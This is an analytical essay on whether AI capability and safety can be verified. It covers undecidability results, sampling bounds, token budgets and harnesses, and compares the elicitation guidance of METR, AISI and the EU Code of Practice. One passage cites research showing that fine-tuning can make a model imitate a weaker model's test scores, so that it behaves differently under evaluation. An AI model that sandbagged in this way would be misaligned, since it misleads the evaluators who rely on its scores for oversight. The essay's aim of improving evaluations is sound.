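Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial alignment condition. This is correct as a statement about all models that can run any program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states the result for "a Turing-complete AGI", which is misleading if it means one particular system. For one frozen model and one string, the question of whether any prompt makes the model print that string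 has a fixed answer. A program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" therefore decides it, although we may not know which. Undecidability requires infinitely many cases, such as all possible models or all possible memory contents of one model.

The same paper uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a verifier must either miss some true safety guarantees or issue false ones. The theorem can apply to a single system, such as a program that searches for a contradiction in the verifier's own axioms and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but the verifier cannot prove it. This limits verification in general, but it gives no reason to think that a system designed for an ordinary purpose must be unverifiable.

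### What evaluators can still establish

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. A checker can still certify some programs as safe and return "unknown" for the rest. People can also prove properties of a particular program, especially if its designer wrote it with the proof in mind.

Running even an arbitrary program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually reveal an exploit if the program prints one on some input, but no finite amount of running can confirm in general that it never will. This matches the common view among evaluators that tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

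A time limit removes the undecidability. An evaluator can find out whether a system prints an exploit within a million tokens of a given prompt by running it for a million tokens. Melo and colleagues propose that AI architectures should guarantee that every run ends, and a harness with a hard token limit already guarantees this. But each run answers the question for only one prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can try them all.

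The configurations of any finite system must eventually repeat, so an evaluator with enough time and storage could find out everything the system will ever do. A summarising chatbot's behaviour is therefore decidable in theory, but the chatbot has far too many possible configurations to test exhaustively in practice. If a problem needs 10^5000 trials, it makes little difference to evaluators that it is decidable.

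Sampling takes much less work. If evaluators draw 10,000 tasks at random from some source and the system fails all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 0.03% of tasks from that source. This works for universal systems too, as long as each attempt has a time limit. The result applies only to the harness and budget used in the test, and it offers little protection against a person who searches for a rare prompt that works.

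Sampling also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites a 2025 paper by van der Weij and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can make a model approximately imitate a weaker model's scores. The evaluator also has to recognise success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that the evaluator's ability to tell outputs apart limits what an evaluation can certify. For instance, an evaluator who cannot distinguish a correct proof from a subtly wrong one may miss a capability that the model displays openly.

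### Capability in principle and within stated resources

The strong argument works only if "can do" means that some memory content and some amount of time would be enough, which we can call capability in principle. A safety rule based on this standard would have to treat a frontier model and a small lookup table alike, since both can be universal when run in a loop with unlimited memory.

Evaluators usually need to know what a system can do with a stated harness, memory, budget, and level of user skill and effort. The universality theorems do not rule out testable upper limits on capability in this sense. Some limits follow from arithmetic. For example, a model that can write only 1,000 tokens and has no tools cannot list the 1,048,575 moves for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. With a Python interpreter, it could print them all using a short program, so the limit depends on both the model and its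 harness.

Cui and colleagues also recommend stating capability claims in terms of explicit resource budgets and what a model can learn. They note that Turing-completeness alone does not determine whether a model can learn a solution or use it robustly.

The theory gives evaluators reason to distrust some safety arguments, because a limit proved for one forward pass does not carry over to the same model with a scratchpad. The proof still helps evaluators judge what the model can do between written tokens, but it is a poor reason to expect a deployed system that writes thousands of tokens to fail.

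A model's score depends on its token budget as well as its weights. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyber tasks at several token budgets. It reported the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend in this length over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the budget affected how fast the field appeared to progress.

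AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the model reaches the token limit. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on cyber ranges at the limit of 100 million tokens. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, within that limit. AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came first.

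A curve that levels off is better evidence of an upper limit. On HealthBench, a test of medical knowledge and advice, AISI found that every model reached a plateau within its usual budget. But a plateau is evidence of a limit only with the harness used. Astra scored far lower with ARC Prize's Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort than it did with better memory and no reasoning effort.

Finally, a model's capabilities can change after a test even if its weights don't. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn out hidden capabilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release. A new harness, a larger budget or a well-filled memory can each draw out such capabilities.

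### What current guidance requires

Published guidance is mostly about measuring what a model can do with limited resources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has example guidelines for measuring what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* relates its tests to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different kinds of malicious users.

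The main European document for companies is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter covers models that could pose very large-scale risks. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The table compares the three on the relevant points, using the code's July 2025 text.

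| Guidance | Tools | Memory | Inference budget | Testing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | "the best available scaffolding + tooling", with at least a command line | "a way to manage long tasks given context-length limits" | Lists more compute for choosing actions among the features it expects of developers' agents | No fixed date; ideally, another team later tries to improve on the result |
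| AISI | Examples include a command line, Python and the internet | No specific requirement in the protocol's summary | Multiple budgets, "including very large budgets for the hardest tasks" | No fixed date in the protocol's summary |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Must match expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" | Not named in the appendix on elicitation | "adequate compute budgets", including for long, parallel and repeated runs | After material changes, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models |

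METR is the most explicit about memory within a task, but its classification of failures can still understate what memory would add. Under its guidelines, evaluators should fix "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, and count "real" ones against the model if reasonable efforts to remove them have failed. Difficulty compressing everything a long task requires into the context window is listed as a real failure, though METR acknowledges that poor scaffolding can cause such failures. Astra's results with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show how much scaffolding can matter.

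AISI gives the most detailed account of token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' cyber capabilities. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether more compute has stopped extending what a model can do. The European code sets no number of tokens, so an evaluator who follows it has to decide what budget is adequate. A budget that was adequate for last year's models may stop this year's models too early.

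The code recognises that a model's effects depend on its surroundings. Although the chapter applies to models, not complete AI systems, signatories accept that they should consider other software and "the computing resources available at inference time" as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it can. They must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, which makes sense if a negative result is only a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

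Developers were already adjusting token and attempt budgets when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the code. The practices it lists include flexible token limits in cyber tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

### When a tested model needs another test

Under the code, companies must reassess a model and update their report on it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", as well as material changes in how other systems use the model. None of these requires new weights. If a company deliberately changes a model it sells, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. It also commits to lighter tests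 at points during the model's life, which it may define by time, inference compute or other factors.

These rules fit the theory well, but they work best for changes that the developer makes or knows about. A customer can build a harness the developer has never seen, as Nvidia did with the one that let Claude Opus 5 clear every level of ARC-AGI-3. The code requires developers to monitor their models after release, which could reveal such a harness, but they can't reassess the model until they learn of it.

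Capability changes are harder to notice when they come from memory that fills up through use. Suppose an agent keeps a file of lessons from every task, and after a year the file enables it to do something it could not do when evaluators tested it with an empty file, even though its weights, tools and token budget are the same. The code's general wording covers this case, because the system's capabilities have changed, but none of its examples mentions accumulated memory. The six-monthly update might not catch the change either. A company is allowed to skip that update if the model's capabilities have not changed, and it may wrongly believe they haven't unless it tests the agent again with the current file.
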